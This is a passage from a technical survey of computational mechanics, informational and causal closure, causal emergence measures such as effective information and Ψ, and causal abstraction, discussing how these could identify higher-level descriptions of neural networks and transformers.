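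Their tools come from computational mechanics, which describes a process by the smallest machine that could produce its statistics. Consider a process that emits 0s and 1s, never emits two 1s in a row, and otherwise picks at random. It has endlessly many possible pasts, but all the pasts that end in 0 lead to the same predictions, and so do all the pasts that end in 1. Each of these two classes is a causal state. In general, two pasts belong to the same causal state if

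P(future | past) = P(future | past′)

for futures of every length. The ε-machine (epsilon-machine) of a process consists of the rule that assigns pasts to causal states and the probabilities of moving between those states while emitting each symbol. Causal states are the coarsest grouping of pasts that loses no predictive power, and they always form a Markov chain, even when the original process does not.

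Let X be a micro-process and Z a macro-process, with Zₜ = f(Xₜ). There are two ways to build a machine that predicts Z. The ε-machine of Z groups the pasts of Z by what they imply about the future of Z. The υ-machine (upsilon-machine), introduced by Rosas and colleagues, instead groups the pasts of X by what they imply about the future of Z. It keeps every distinction in X that matters for the future of Z and drops the rest.

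In the original four-state chain, the υ-machine has two states, because states 1 and 2 give the same probabilities for every sequence of As and Bs, and so do states 3 and 4. After the change to row two, it has four. States 1 and 2 now give different probabilities for the next macro-state. States 3 and 4 still give the same probabilities for the next macro-state, but not for the one after it. The probability that the next two macro-states are both A is 0.16 from state 3 and 0.22 from state 4.

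### Three kinds of closure

Rosas and colleagues use these machines to define three properties that a macro-process might have.

- Z is informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the micro-past does: I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z). Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.
- Z is causally closed if its ε-machine and its υ-machine are equivalent, meaning that their states correspond one to one.
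- Z is computationally closed if its ε-machine is a coarse-graining of the ε-machine of X, so that each causal state of X falls inside exactly one causal state of Z.

A higher level is computationally closed if coarse-graining the data and then finding the best theory of the result gives the same theory as finding the best theory of the micro-process and then coarse-graining that. For most groupings, the two procedures give different theories.

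The paper's first theorem is that informational and causal closure are equivalent. This is surprising because equal predictive power sounds like a weaker condition than having the same machine. The proof depends on both machines being as small as possible. The υ-machine keeps all the information that the micro-past has about the macro-future, and the ε-machine of Z keeps all that the macro-past has. If the two amounts are equal, the states of the ε-machine predict the macro-future as well as those of the υ-machine. Since neither machine makes unnecessary distinctions, their states must match.

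The second theorem is that causal closure implies computational closure if f depends only on the present micro-state. The converse is false. In a counterexample the paper adapts from earlier work, states 1 and 3 each move to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 each move to 3 or 4 with equal probability. If we group 1 and 2 as A and 3 and 4 as B, and start in each of the four states with equal probability, the sequence of As and Bs is indistinguishable from tosses of a fair coin. Its ε-machine has a single state, which is a coarse-graining of any machine, so the macro-process is computationally closed. But it is not causally closed, because the present micro-state determines the next macro-state, with 1 and 3 always leading to A and 2 and 4 always leading to B.

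The As and Bs in this example form a Markov chain, but no amount of macro-data would reveal that they are predictable from the lower-level details. Someone who studies a network only through its macro-variables could miss the same kind of predictability, because showing that a macro-process is Markov is not enough to show that it is closed.

A third theorem shows that, under mild conditions, finding informationally closed levels amounts to finding strongly lumpable groupings of the causal states, meaning that the grouped process is Markov whatever the starting probabilities. Computational closure corresponds to weak lumpability, which has to hold only for some starting probabilities. For example, the coin-like chain no longer behaves like a coin if it starts in state 1, because its next macro-state is then certain to be A. Informational closure is thus more robust, because it does not depend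 on how often the system visits each state.

Despite its name, causal closure is equivalent to a statement about prediction, so it supports claims about interventions only if the probabilities stay the same when someone intervenes. Rosas and colleagues say that this requires a fully observed system, and that otherwise causal states are only a best guess at the causes. A neural network is fully observed, but researchers can push its activations into combinations that no ordinary input produces, and statistics from ordinary inputs provide little information about those combinations.

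### Measuring the leak

Few levels outside textbooks are exactly closed, so the practical question is how much they leak. The leak is the extra information that the micro-past gives about the macro-future:

leak = I(past of X; future of Z) − I(past of Z; future of Z).

It is zero for a closed level and positive otherwise. Atay and colleagues use a one-step version, which compares the uncertainty about the next macro-state given the present macro-state with the uncertainty given the present micro-state. For the altered four-state chain, this is about 0.055 bits per step, or 6% of the uncertainty that remains once we know whether the system is in A or B. All of it comes from A, because states 3 and 4 still give the same probabilities for the next macro-state.

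The two versions can give different results. Suppose a system cycles through a, b, c and d, and we group a and b as A and c and d as B. The macro-sequence then repeats AABB. The current macro-state alone doesn't determine the next one, but the micro-state does, so the one-step leak is a full bit. But the last two macro-states also determine the next one, so nothing leaks by the definition of Rosas and colleagues. A researcher therefore has to say how much memory the macro-description may use before calling a network's macro-level leaky.

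Another option is to measure the worst error instead of the average information. Atay and colleagues define

δ = max over x of ‖π(φ(x)) − ψ(π(x))‖,

where x ranges over whichever states are of interest. In the altered chain, let ψ use the average probability of 0.65 for staying in A. The largest error is then 0.25, which occurs in state 2. The two measures come apart when failures are rare. Suppose that a state like 2, which stays in A with probability 0.4 instead of 0.8, accounts for one visit to A in ten thousand. The leak falls to about 0.00006 bits per visit, while δ is still about 0.4. A small average leak therefore does not rule out the rare failures that Hendrycks and Hiscott warn about.

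### Nested levels and a memory network

A system can have several closed levels at once. Rosas and colleagues show that these levels form a lattice, in which some levels are coarsenings of others and any two have a common coarsening and a common refinement. In one of their examples, a walker moves at random around a network of tightly connected communities. The walker's current community forms a closed level, because the chance of moving to another community is the same from every node in the current one. The size of that community forms a coarser closed level. Even ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways, so considering only closed levels greatly narrows the search.

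The case study closest to machine learning is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory. It has n neurons, each of which is either on (+1) or off (−1), and every neuron is connected to every other. A formula sets the weights so that the network stores m patterns. When it starts from a damaged version of one pattern, it tends to settle into the complete version. Rosas and colleagues take as macro-variables the m overlaps between the present state and the stored patterns:

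Z^μ = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ^μ Xᵢ,

where Xᵢ is the state of neuron i and pᵢ^μ is its value in pattern μ. An overlap of 1 means a perfect match, and an overlap near 0 means no resemblance. Because the formula builds the weights out of the same patterns, the total input to neuron j simplifies to Σ_μ pⱼ^μ Z^μ. The individual neurons have dropped out, and the next state depends on the present one only through the overlaps. The overlaps are therefore closed, and the network "decides" which memory to recall at the level of patterns.

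The follow-up paper *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) explains where many such levels come from. If a set of transformations leaves a Markov process's transition probabilities unchanged, grouping the states that those transformations turn into one another gives a closed level. Smaller sets of transformations give finer levels. Rosas stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection, 24 patterns in all, in Hopfield networks of 20 × 20 neurons. Ignoring all rotations and reflections gives a level that records only the letter, while ignoring only rotations gives a finer level that also records whether the letter is mirrored. When he used each level's state to predict its state 250 steps later, the symmetry-based levels did substantially better than random groupings with the same number of macro-states.

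Matching the number of macro-states makes this a fair comparison, but random groupings are a weak baseline. The experiment also measures only how well each level predicts itself, whereas closure depends on how much better the micro-state would predict that level. The proof covers this second comparison, but it relies on symmetry and a formula for the weights, and backpropagation provides neither. Symmetry is sufficient for closure but not necessary. The original four-state chain is lumpable even though no swap of its states leaves the probabilities unchanged. A language model might also have closed levels, but nobody can identify them from its design.

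### Levels that are closed for trivial reasons

A description can be closed but useless. A variable that always equals 1 predicts its own future perfectly, so the micro-state can't improve the prediction. Pure noise is also closed if nothing in the whole system's past helps predict its future, because the micro-state then adds nothing. The complete micro-state is also a closed description of itself. A search that rewards only a small leak will find these descriptions first.

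Rosas and colleagues class constants and noise as computationally trivial because the ε-machine of each has a single state. Two cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, show that the distinction between trivial and non-trivial can be subtle. In rule 150, a cell is on at the next step if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are on now. The parity of the number of cells that are on (whether it is odd or even) then never changes, and since it can be either, the system stores one bit. Rule 60 works the same way but uses only one neighbour. Parity is also conserved after the first step, but it is always even, so it carries no information.

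To be useful, a level needs macro-variables that determine the behaviour we want to explain, as well as a non-trivial ε-machine. For example, while a language model writes in a fixed-length verse form, the position of the next word in the current line might be closed and change in a regular way, but we couldn't use it to determine whether the model is lying. One way to get suitable macro-variables is to start with groups that differ in the behaviour and split them, as we did with A and B, until the description closes. As with the altered chain, the splitting may not stop until it reaches the micro-level.

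The same problem arises when researchers train a program to discover macro-variables. In *Learning Macroscopic Dynamics without Reconstructing Microscopic States*, Han, Zhao and Li (2026) studied programs that learn a compressed state together with a rule for predicting its next value. Such a program can cut its training error by shrinking the compressed states towards zero, because the differences between predicted and actual states shrink too, but its forecasts of the macro-variables stay poor. Requiring the program to reconstruct the full micro-state prevents this but can use up the limited space in the compressed state on details that vary a lot and don't matter. Han and colleagues instead choose in advance which macro-variables to predict. Their method forecast a spreading epidemic, a mixture of particles and a stretching polymer better than the alternatives they compared it with.

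*Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) raises the more basic objection that passing a test of closure or lumpability shows that a macro-description is consistent with the micro-description, but not what the macro-level adds to the system's causal workings. Showing that requires a measure of causal strength, such as effective information. This is a strong objection to treating closure as proof that the macro-level has causal influence of its own, but a weaker one if the aim is to find out which details we can safely ignore, because closure answers that directly.

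### What counts as time in a transformer

Closure is about prediction over time. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has at least three things that could count as time, and they lead to different tests.

The first is depth. The micro-state is then the activations at one layer for every position in the text, and the next state is the activations at the following layer. A macro-variable is closed over one layer if any two texts that agree on its value at that layer also agree at the next. Because the activations at one layer determine those at the next, any uncertainty that remains about the macro-variable's next value is leak. But each layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step, whereas Rosas and colleagues assume statistics that stay the same over time. The macro-variables may also need a separate definition at each layer. *Emergent Hierarchical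 Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) treats depth as time. It averages activations over all the tokens in a text and models how the average changes through the layers as a nearly Markov process. Averaging discards which token is where, and later layers use that information. As the coin-like chain showed, a nearly Markov sequence could still leak a great deal.

The second option is to use generated tokens, which suits claims about personas or plans. Each new token depends on all the preceding text, so the text so far is the micro-state. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) points out that a vocabulary of V tokens allows Vᵗ possible texts of length t. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁴⁷ texts. The same paper proposes treating texts as equivalent when they lead to the same future behaviour, which is the idea behind causal states. A persona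 would be closed if its state so far predicted its later states as well as the full text did. Users complicate the test, because their messages also affect what happens next and the model doesn't determine them. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) extends computational mechanics to cover an agent and its surroundings, separately or together, but leaves trained AI models to future work.

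A variable can matter across layers without lasting across tokens. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) tests for this difference in four-layer transformers trained to keep a running product of symbols. For example, if each symbol is a way of shuffling some objects, the running product is the overall shuffle. A coarser description records only whether that shuffle takes an odd or even number of swaps. This description is closed once we know the next input, since an odd number of swaps followed by another odd number makes an even total. The networks represented coarse classes like this in a small part of their activations, and replacing that part changed the class they predicted at that position. The researchers tested separately whether the change carried over to later predictions, which it should if the network keeps updating the class as a state rather than working it out afresh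 at each position.

The third candidate is training, where the micro-state is the set of weights and each step is an update. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give exact results in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*. Their simplest network multiplies two weights, a and w, and training pushes the product towards 2. The settings (1, 1) and (2, ½) both give an output of 1, but the output starts to rise at a rate of 2 from the first and 4.25 from the second, so the output alone is not closed. Adding the variable K = a² + w², which sets the speed of learning, makes the description closed, but it then has as many variables as there are weights.

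Larger networks can be described with far fewer numbers than they contain. Wang and colleagues trained a network with 240 hidden neurons and 720 adjustable numbers on three data points. The neurons fell into three groups, and those in each group were active for the same inputs and silent for the same others. Five averages per group, 15 numbers in all, reproduced the network's outputs throughout training to within about 10⁻¹³. A standard approximation that holds the speed of learning fixed drifted away from the actual outputs.

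The result holds only while no neuron switches between silent and active on any of the data points, and the run was short enough that none did. Wang and colleagues do not claim a similar closure for the smooth activation functions that many language models use. The 15 numbers describe the outputs only on the three training inputs. For a network of this kind, any smooth and exact description of the outputs on all inputs needs at least two-thirds as many variables as there are weights. How much the network can be simplified therefore depends on which inputs the description must cover. Because the closed level describes changes during training, even a perfect one would explain how the network learns but not what algorithm it runs afterwards.

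### Estimation, and what exists for trained networks

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of closure for a proposed macro-level of a large language model. One reason is that the quantities are hard to estimate. Rosas and colleagues say that applying their theory to data from large systems is not straightforward, mainly because the ε-machines can be huge.

In a model of a gas, each of n molecules sits in one of two chambers, and at each step at most one of them switches. The number in the left chamber is closed, because how it changes doesn't depend on which molecules are there. Rosas considers an observer who has a noisy reading of every molecule and tracks the probability of each possible arrangement. With 40 molecules, one update would take a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second about fourteen days, and with 50 it would take around forty thousand years. Tracking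 only the number of molecules on the left takes a few femtoseconds, though it loses some of the information in the readings. Symmetry guarantees that this number is closed, but researchers would have to establish closure in a network from data, and a single layer has thousands of activations at every position.

One workaround is to train two predictors of the macro-future, one that sees only the macro-past and another that also sees the activations, and compare their errors on new data. This comparison underestimates the leak if the second predictor is too weak to use what the activations contain, and overestimates it if the first is too weak. A report that a level is closed is therefore only as reliable as the best attempt to find a leak. The estimate also depends on which inputs the researchers used.

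*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) applies related ideas to a transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. An ideal observer would keep updating the probabilities of the three states, and because these add up to one, each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle. For this process, the points form an intricate fractal. Nearly the same fractal appears in a two-dimensional slice of the transformer's activations. This is good evidence that the network learned the distinctions that matter for predicting its data, as computational mechanics would suggest. The paper does not test closure, which would require taking a coarser summary of those activations and checking whether the details left out help to predict the summary's future.

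*Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports a measure called Ψ, which compares how well a macro-state predicts its own future with the sum of how well each micro-variable predicts that future alone. During learning, Ψ neither rose nor fell steadily, either in artificial networks or in recordings from rats learning a maze. But Ψ can be high even when the micro-variables together hold much information about the macro-future that the macro-state lacks. Two neurons may each carry no information about the macro-future on their own and still determine it together, and Ψ counts only the information each carries alone.

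## Causal emergence: measuring whether a coarser description is causally stronger

If a higher level is closed, we can ignore the details below it, but the level may still be just a convenient summary. *Emergence as the conversion of information* calls this the null hypothesis of reductionism. On this view, coarse descriptions only save computation, because compressing a description can never add information to it.

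Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, proposed a measure of how strongly a system's present state determines its next state. A coarse, macro-level description can score higher on this measure than the micro-level description of the same system, which they call causal emergence. In their examples, the micro-mechanisms still completely determine the macro-mechanisms, and they don't claim that the macro-level is independent of the micro-level.

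### Effective information

The score is called effective information. An experimenter puts the system into a state chosen at random, with every state equally likely, and observes the next state. Effective information is the number of bits of information that the next state provides about the chosen one. A light switch that always works scores 1 bit, and a dial with 256 positions for 256 levels of brightness scores 8 bits. If the bulb stays off one time in five when the switch is up, the switch scores 0.61 bits.

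For a system with n states, Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, writes this as

EI = (1/n) Σᵢ D(Pᵢ ‖ P̄),

where Pᵢ is the distribution of next states from state i, P̄ is the average of these distributions, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one distribution is from another.

Suppose a system has four states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it moves to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and from state 4 it never moves. When the experimenter picks each state a quarter of the time, each state also comes next a quarter of the time, so P̄ is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). From state 1, the system reaches each of three states with probability ⅓ instead of ¼, which gives a divergence of log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. States 2 and 3 give the same. State 4 leads to itself with probability 1 instead of ¼, which gives log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The average is

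EI(micro) = (3 × 0.415 + 2) / 4 ≈ 0.81 bits.

We can now group states 1, 2 and 3 as A and rename state 4 as B. A always leads to A, and B to B. Each macro-state leads to itself with probability 1, compared with an average of ½ across the two starting macro-states, so each gives log₂ 2, or 1 bit, and EI(macro) is their average, 1 bit. This is 0.19 bits higher than EI(micro). The gap grows with the number of noisy states. With 999 of them and one fixed state, EI(micro) is about 0.011 bits and EI(macro) is still 1 bit.

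### Noise and many-to-one transitions

Hoel splits the score into two factors:

EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy).

Determinism is 1 if every state has only one possible successor and 0 if every transition is completely random. Degeneracy is high if many states lead to the same successor. Effectiveness is determinism minus degeneracy. In the example, the micro-level has a size factor of 2, a determinism of 0.41 and no degeneracy. Grouping halves the size factor to 1 but raises effectiveness from 0.41 to 1, so the product of the two goes up.

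The same gain can occur without noise. Suppose states 1, 2 and 3 all move to state 1 with certainty. Determinism is then 1, but degeneracy is 0.59, so effectiveness is again 0.41 and effective information 0.81 bits. Noise leaves the experimenter unsure what a chosen state will lead to, while many-to-one transitions leave someone who sees the result unsure which state led to it. Grouping states 1 to 3 removes the uncertainty in both cases.

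This matters for deterministic networks, where many-to-one transitions are the only possible source of a gain. Hoel's example is a network of six AND gates, each of which switches on only if both its inputs were on. It scores 2.43 bits at the gate level and 3 bits at the best macro-level. We get these numbers if the gates form three pairs and both gates in a pair take their inputs from the same pair. Three of a pair's four states then lead to "both off" and one leads to "both on", so each pair contributes 0.81 bits. If we describe each pair only as fully on or not, it contributes 1 bit.

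If a deterministic system never sends two states to the same successor, the micro-level has the highest possible score, log₂ n for n states. Any grouping has fewer states, so it scores lower. Causal emergence therefore can't occur in a reversible system, however useful a coarse description of it might be.

### Which interventions to count

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, argued in 2017 that the whole effect is "a normalization issue". The micro-level score assumes that the experimenter picks each of the four states equally often. The macro-level score assumes that she picks A and B equally often, which means picking state 4 half the time. If she uses the same choices at both levels, the gain disappears:

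| How often she picks states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Micro-level | Macro-level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| ⅙, ⅙, ⅙, ½ | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the micro-level score in the upper row with the macro-level score in the lower row. When the choices match, the macro-level score can never be higher, because anyone who knows the micro-state can work out the macro-state. Aaronson doesn't deny that higher-level causes exist. He says he scratched his nose because it itched, and that no reductionist would disagree.

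Hoel had already connected his measure to Claude Shannon's channel capacity, the most information a noisy channel can carry under the best choice of inputs. In the example the capacity is 1 bit, and choosing between A and B attains it, much as an error-correcting code makes good use of a noisy telephone line. This is a real fact about the system, but it also follows from the micro-description, since capacity depends only on the micro-level transition probabilities.

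Hoel replies in *a primer on causal emergence* (The Intrinsic Perspective) that matching the interventions has absurd consequences. To measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, we would have to weight "up" and "down" by the number of atomic arrangements that realise each. Doctors running a trial assign patients to treatments at random without considering how many molecular states each treatment covers. He also argues that if a macro-model leaves out one part of a system, matching the interventions would require leaving that part out of the micro-model too, and we would be comparing a model with itself.

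The reply is a good defence of uniform choices for measuring one macro-level relationship. It is less convincing as a defence of subtracting one score from another, because the two scores measure different things, one for a random choice among four options and the other for a random choice between two. The experimenter does better with the two options, but someone with full control over the micro-states could imitate that choice and get the same 1 bit.

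Hoel thinks a better criticism is that nobody has proved effective information is the right measure of causation. Later work tried to show that the choice of measure hardly matters. *Consilience in Causation* reports macro-level gains for more than a dozen measures from philosophy, statistics and other fields, with effective information the most conservative. An earlier version, *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), also varied the distribution of interventions. The only combination of measure and distribution without a gain was overall effective information under the distribution the system itself produces, which is Aaronson's point.

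The agreement among the measures is weaker evidence than it seems. The proposed explanation is that they all combine the same two quantities, how sufficient a cause is for its effect and how necessary it is. The measures are therefore not independent in the way Wimsatt's robustness requires.

### Groups whose members behave differently

States 1, 2 and 3 in the example can reasonably be grouped because they are interchangeable, but effective information can also increase when we group states that behave differently. If state 3 instead moves to any of the four states with equal probability, the system leaves A a quarter of the time from state 3 but never from states 1 or 2. The micro-level then scores 0.69 bits, while the two-state description scores 0.79, the highest of any grouping. The highest-scoring level is therefore not closed, and the effect of setting the system to A depends on which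 member of A we choose.

Hoel makes the effect definite by averaging over the members of A with equal weights. This is a convention that may not match how a system actually reaches A. If an experimenter always reached A through state 3, the average would be wrong every time. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, lists this ambiguity among the criticisms of the theory. Another criticism is that the result can depend on whether we coarse-grain over states or over time first. The best description of one step may therefore not be the best description of two. In a neural network, the best macro-level could depend on whether we compare a layer with the next one or with the one after that.

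The survey also describes an objection from the philosopher Joe Dewhurst, who reads the theory as epistemological. In his view, a higher score shows that a macro-level explanation is more informative, but not that the macro-level has new causal powers. Anyone looking for a useful level of description in a network can accept this reading, since they only need a good explanation. But then they need a reason to think effective information measures how good an explanation is.

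### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel revised the theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0* for three reasons: effective information needs the uniform distribution, it misses some cases of emergence, and it picks out one best scale even though computers and brains seem to work at several.

The new version starts from two quantities. The sufficiency of a cause c for an effect e is P(e | c), and its necessity is 1 minus the probability of e when c does not occur. The exact arrangement of the air molecules in a room is enough to make a thermostat read 20°C, but it isn't necessary, because many other arrangements would give the same reading. Determinism generalises sufficiency, and specificity, which is 1 minus degeneracy, generalises necessity. The score is

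CP = determinism + specificity − 1.

CP stands for "causal primitives". In this form it equals the old effectiveness, so the measure no longer includes the size factor, log₂ n. Hoel also discards groupings whose dynamics are inconsistent with the micro-level dynamics, which the original search for maximum effective information did not do.

He then follows a path from the micro-level to a macro-level, grouping more states at each step, and credits each scale with the increase in CP it brings. In the original four-state example, CP is 0.41 at the micro-level, 0.58 after we group states 1 and 2, and 1 after we add state 3. The intermediate scale therefore contributes 0.17 and the final one 0.42. Hoel calls the entropy of these contributions emergent complexity. It is low if one scale provides nearly all the gain and high if many scales share it. He compares two eight-state systems. The one with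 extra structure at an intermediate scale has the higher emergent complexity, 2.07 bits against 1.67, although its total gain in CP is only about half as large.

Removing the size factor changes which systems count as emergent. If eight states are split into two groups of four and each state moves at random within its own group, effective information is 1 bit at both levels, so the 2013 theory finds no emergence. CP, however, rises from ⅓ for the states to 1 for the groups. Hoel considers this a clear improvement, since the two groups are the obvious way to describe the system. He adds that CP still rises even if we use the distribution the system itself produces and coarse-grain it for the macro level, as Aaronson demanded.

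It persists because, with matched distributions, the new score (CP) is the information that passes from one state to the next divided by log₂ n, the most that could pass between n states. The macro-level still can't carry more information than the micro-level. In this example both carry 1 bit, and CP rises only because we divide by 1 instead of 3. A gain in CP therefore means that the macro-level transmits a larger share of the information it could. That is a good property in a description, but it is closer to efficient compression than to extra causal power, and Hoel presents the theory as going beyond compression.

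### Hierarchies of scales

A single path covers only a few of the possible scales. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) extend the analysis to all of them by arranging every possible grouping in a lattice from finest to coarsest. They credit each grouping only with the amount by which its CP exceeds that of the best grouping below it. They call the groupings with a positive amount the emergent hierarchy.

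Our four-state example has fifteen possible groupings, and most of them lower the score. Only four raise it. One merges states 1, 2 and 3, and each of the others merges two of those three. In a six-state system that Jansma and Hoel analyse, CP is 0.63 at the micro-level. It rises to 0.84 if we group the states into the right pairs and falls to 0.13 with another grouping.

A hierarchy is top-heavy if most of the gain comes from the coarsest scales and bottom-heavy if it comes from scales near the micro-level. Researchers have also built systems with a single emergent scale, and have shifted a growing network from bottom-heavy to top-heavy by changing its growth rule. These systems are useful because their hierarchy is known in advance, but they do not provide an independent check on the theory, since the same score defines the hierarchy and detects it.

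The method also requires a complete and correct table of transition probabilities. No such table exists for a language model, and one would be far too large to write down. Even eight states allow 4,140 groupings, so Jansma and Hoel search larger systems by sampling promising branches of the lattice.

### Comparing a whole with its parts

Fernando Rosas, Pedro Mediano and colleagues developed an alternative in 2020 that doesn't involve setting a system to random states. It starts from a decomposition of information into three kinds. Information is redundant if several parts each carry it, unique if only one part does, and synergistic if it is available only from several parts together. A macro-variable V is emergent if it involves synergy about its own future. The practical test uses the measure Ψ mentioned earlier, which is defined as

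Ψ = I(V; V′) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; V′),

where V′ is the next value of V and Xᵢ is the state of part i. A value above zero is enough to show that V is emergent.

Two further measures, Δ and Γ, describe how V relates to individual parts. A positive Δ indicates what the theory calls downward causation, where V gives more information about some part's future than the individual parts do when their separate contributions are added up. Γ measures how much information V gives about the future of any single part. If Γ is zero while Ψ is positive, V is causally decoupled. For example, suppose ten cells switch on and off at random, except that the number of cells that are on is always even or always odd. This parity predicts its own future perfectly but gives no information about the future of any one cell.

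Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, point out that Ψ subtracts information shared by many parts once for each part, a defect that gets worse as systems grow. Suppose each of the ten cells also stores a copy of the same unchanging bit, and let V consist of that bit and the parity. V carries 2 bits about its own future. Each cell carries 1 bit about V's future, from its copy, so Ψ is 2 − 10 = −8, although the parity is as emergent as before.

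Sas and colleagues add the shared information back in stages. The first correction adds (n − 1) times the information that all n parts share, here 9 × 1 bit, which brings the score to 1 bit, exactly the contribution of the parity. Later corrections account for information shared by smaller sets of parts. They make the score more accurate but require many more terms, so researchers can use fewer corrections to save computing time. With these estimators, Sas and colleagues detected emergence in simulated flocks of ten and in data from real flocks.

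The corrections require choosing among several definitions of redundancy. Sas and colleagues define it as the smallest amount of information that any part provides, and say that other definitions usually give qualitatively similar results. They also caution that these measures capture statistical dependence, not causal mechanisms, despite the word "causal" in the theory's name. Hoel makes the related objection that if a switch is almost always up, the data contain very little information about its effect, even if it controls a light bulb perfectly. Effective information avoids this problem by imposing an artificial distribution, which Ψ doesn't do.

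### Better by which measure

The disagreements so far concern what a macro-level should be better at. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, leave that open and make it an explicit part of the definition. They use category theory, the mathematics of objects and the composable arrows between them. Each description of a system is a category, and a coarse-graining is a functor, a map that carries objects to objects and arrows to arrows while preserving how the arrows compose. On their definition, a coarse-graining Q shows emergence relative to an attribute P if

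- Q is admissible, meaning that it preserves whatever structure the investigator requires;
- Q is nontrivial, meaning that it does more than rename things;
- P is strictly better in the macro-description than in the micro-description.

The 2013 theory is the special case where P is effective information. Closure should be part of admissibility, so that a level's score counts only if the level is accurate. This would rule out leaky groupings like the one that effective information favoured above.

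The definition also covers systems that do not change over time. Liu and Zhang reduce two 450-node networks to nine communities each. In one, nodes are densely connected within communities and sparsely connected between them, and the reduction raises the network's efficiency, density and clustering. In the other, the communities form a ring, and the reduction lowers all three. The same amount of coarse-graining can therefore have opposite effects on different systems.

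Liu and Zhang acknowledge that such a general definition risks becoming "a restatement that a preferred description scores better by a preferred measure" unless there are independent reasons for the choice of P. They recommend fixing the attribute and the constraints before looking for a favourable grouping. They also say that their examples compare attributes without fully constructing the categories and functors. The framework is useful mainly as a checklist. If someone claims that a macro-level of a network is emergent, we can ask what it is better at, what accuracy they required, and when they chose the measure.

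### Applying the measures to neural networks

In an early attempt in 2020, Marrow, Michaud and Hoel measured effective information between the layers of neural networks during training. Extending this method to search for macro-levels in a language model runs into the two problems described above. Because the activations at one layer determine those at the next, any gain in effective information across layers could only come from different activations that lead to the same result. If the layers keep different activations distinct, there is no emergence under the original theory, even if an algorithm describes the network very well.

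The uniform distribution is also a much stranger assumption for a large neural network than for a four-state system. A layer with 1,000 activations of 16 bits each has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and real text produces almost none of them. A score that weights all states equally would mostly describe how the network responds to activations that real text never produces. Restricting the score to activations that real inputs produce makes it more relevant, but then Aaronson's argument applies again.

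Recent studies of trained networks have mostly used information decomposition instead. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* uses a compressed representation of a recurrent network's activity as V. Because Ψ can be negative in large systems, the study divides it by its absolute value at the start of training and tracks the ratio during training. The ratio shows whether Ψ rises or falls, but a rise could come from more synergy or from less double-counted redundancy.

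In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) estimated the causal emergence of agents' internal representations as the agents learned by trial and error to earn rewards. In successful agents, causal emergence early in training consistently predicted the final reward, and in most tasks the representations changed as rewards improved. These correlations don't show that the higher level produced the reward, since good training could raise both causal emergence and reward. To find out whether a macro-variable in a trained network affects behaviour, researchers have to change that variable and see what the network does.

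## Causal abstraction: testing a higher-level model by intervention

To test a higher-level description by causal abstraction, researchers write it as a causal model, usually an algorithm. They then change the network's activations and check whether the network responds as the algorithm would.

A structural causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for each variable, called its mechanism, that computes its value from other variables. For example, a model that adds three numbers x, y and z might have an intermediate variable S with the mechanism S = x + y, and an output O with the mechanism O = S + z. On the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and O is 6. An intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. If we set S to 9, O becomes 12, although x and y are still 1 and 2.

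A model that first computes y + z gives the same output for every input, so distinguishing the two requires intervening on their intermediate variables, which differ. A neural network is also a causal model, with activations as its variables and weights that determine their mechanisms.

### Two routes to one answer

Let L be the network and H the algorithm. A map τ translates each state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and a map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. There are then two ways to work out the algorithm's state after an intervention i. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention first and run the algorithm. H is an exact transformation of L if the two routes always agree:

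τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)) for every intervention i under study.

Mathematicians say that the square formed by the two routes commutes. The equation has the same form as the one for closure, but with an intervention and a run instead of a step in time. It also makes Woodward's stronger requirement precise. If ω translates two different changes to the network into the same change to the algorithm, both must have the same effect at the higher level.

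In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformations and noted that they had no criterion for choosing among those a system might have. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern distinguished several kinds of abstraction. Interpretability researchers mostly use one of these, constructive abstraction, in which each macro-variable has its own separate set of micro-variables and a function that computes its value from that set. The macro-model ignores any micro-variables that belong to no set. Beckers and Halpern call constructive abstraction the cleanest notion, though they think weaker ones suit some applications better.

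*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) adapted the theory to neural networks. Geiger and colleagues show that matching a network to an algorithm in this constructive way always amounts to dropping some variables, merging others into groups, and then merging some of the groups' values. One example is a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, a and b. Three hidden neurons compute a − b, b − a and a + b, with negative results set to zero, and the output is half their total. For 3 and 5, the neurons hold 0, 2 and 8, and the output is 5. Geiger and colleagues drop the third neuron, merge the other two, and reduce their values to one bit, which records whether a is at least as large as b. The resulting algorithm returns a if the bit is 1 and b if it is 0.

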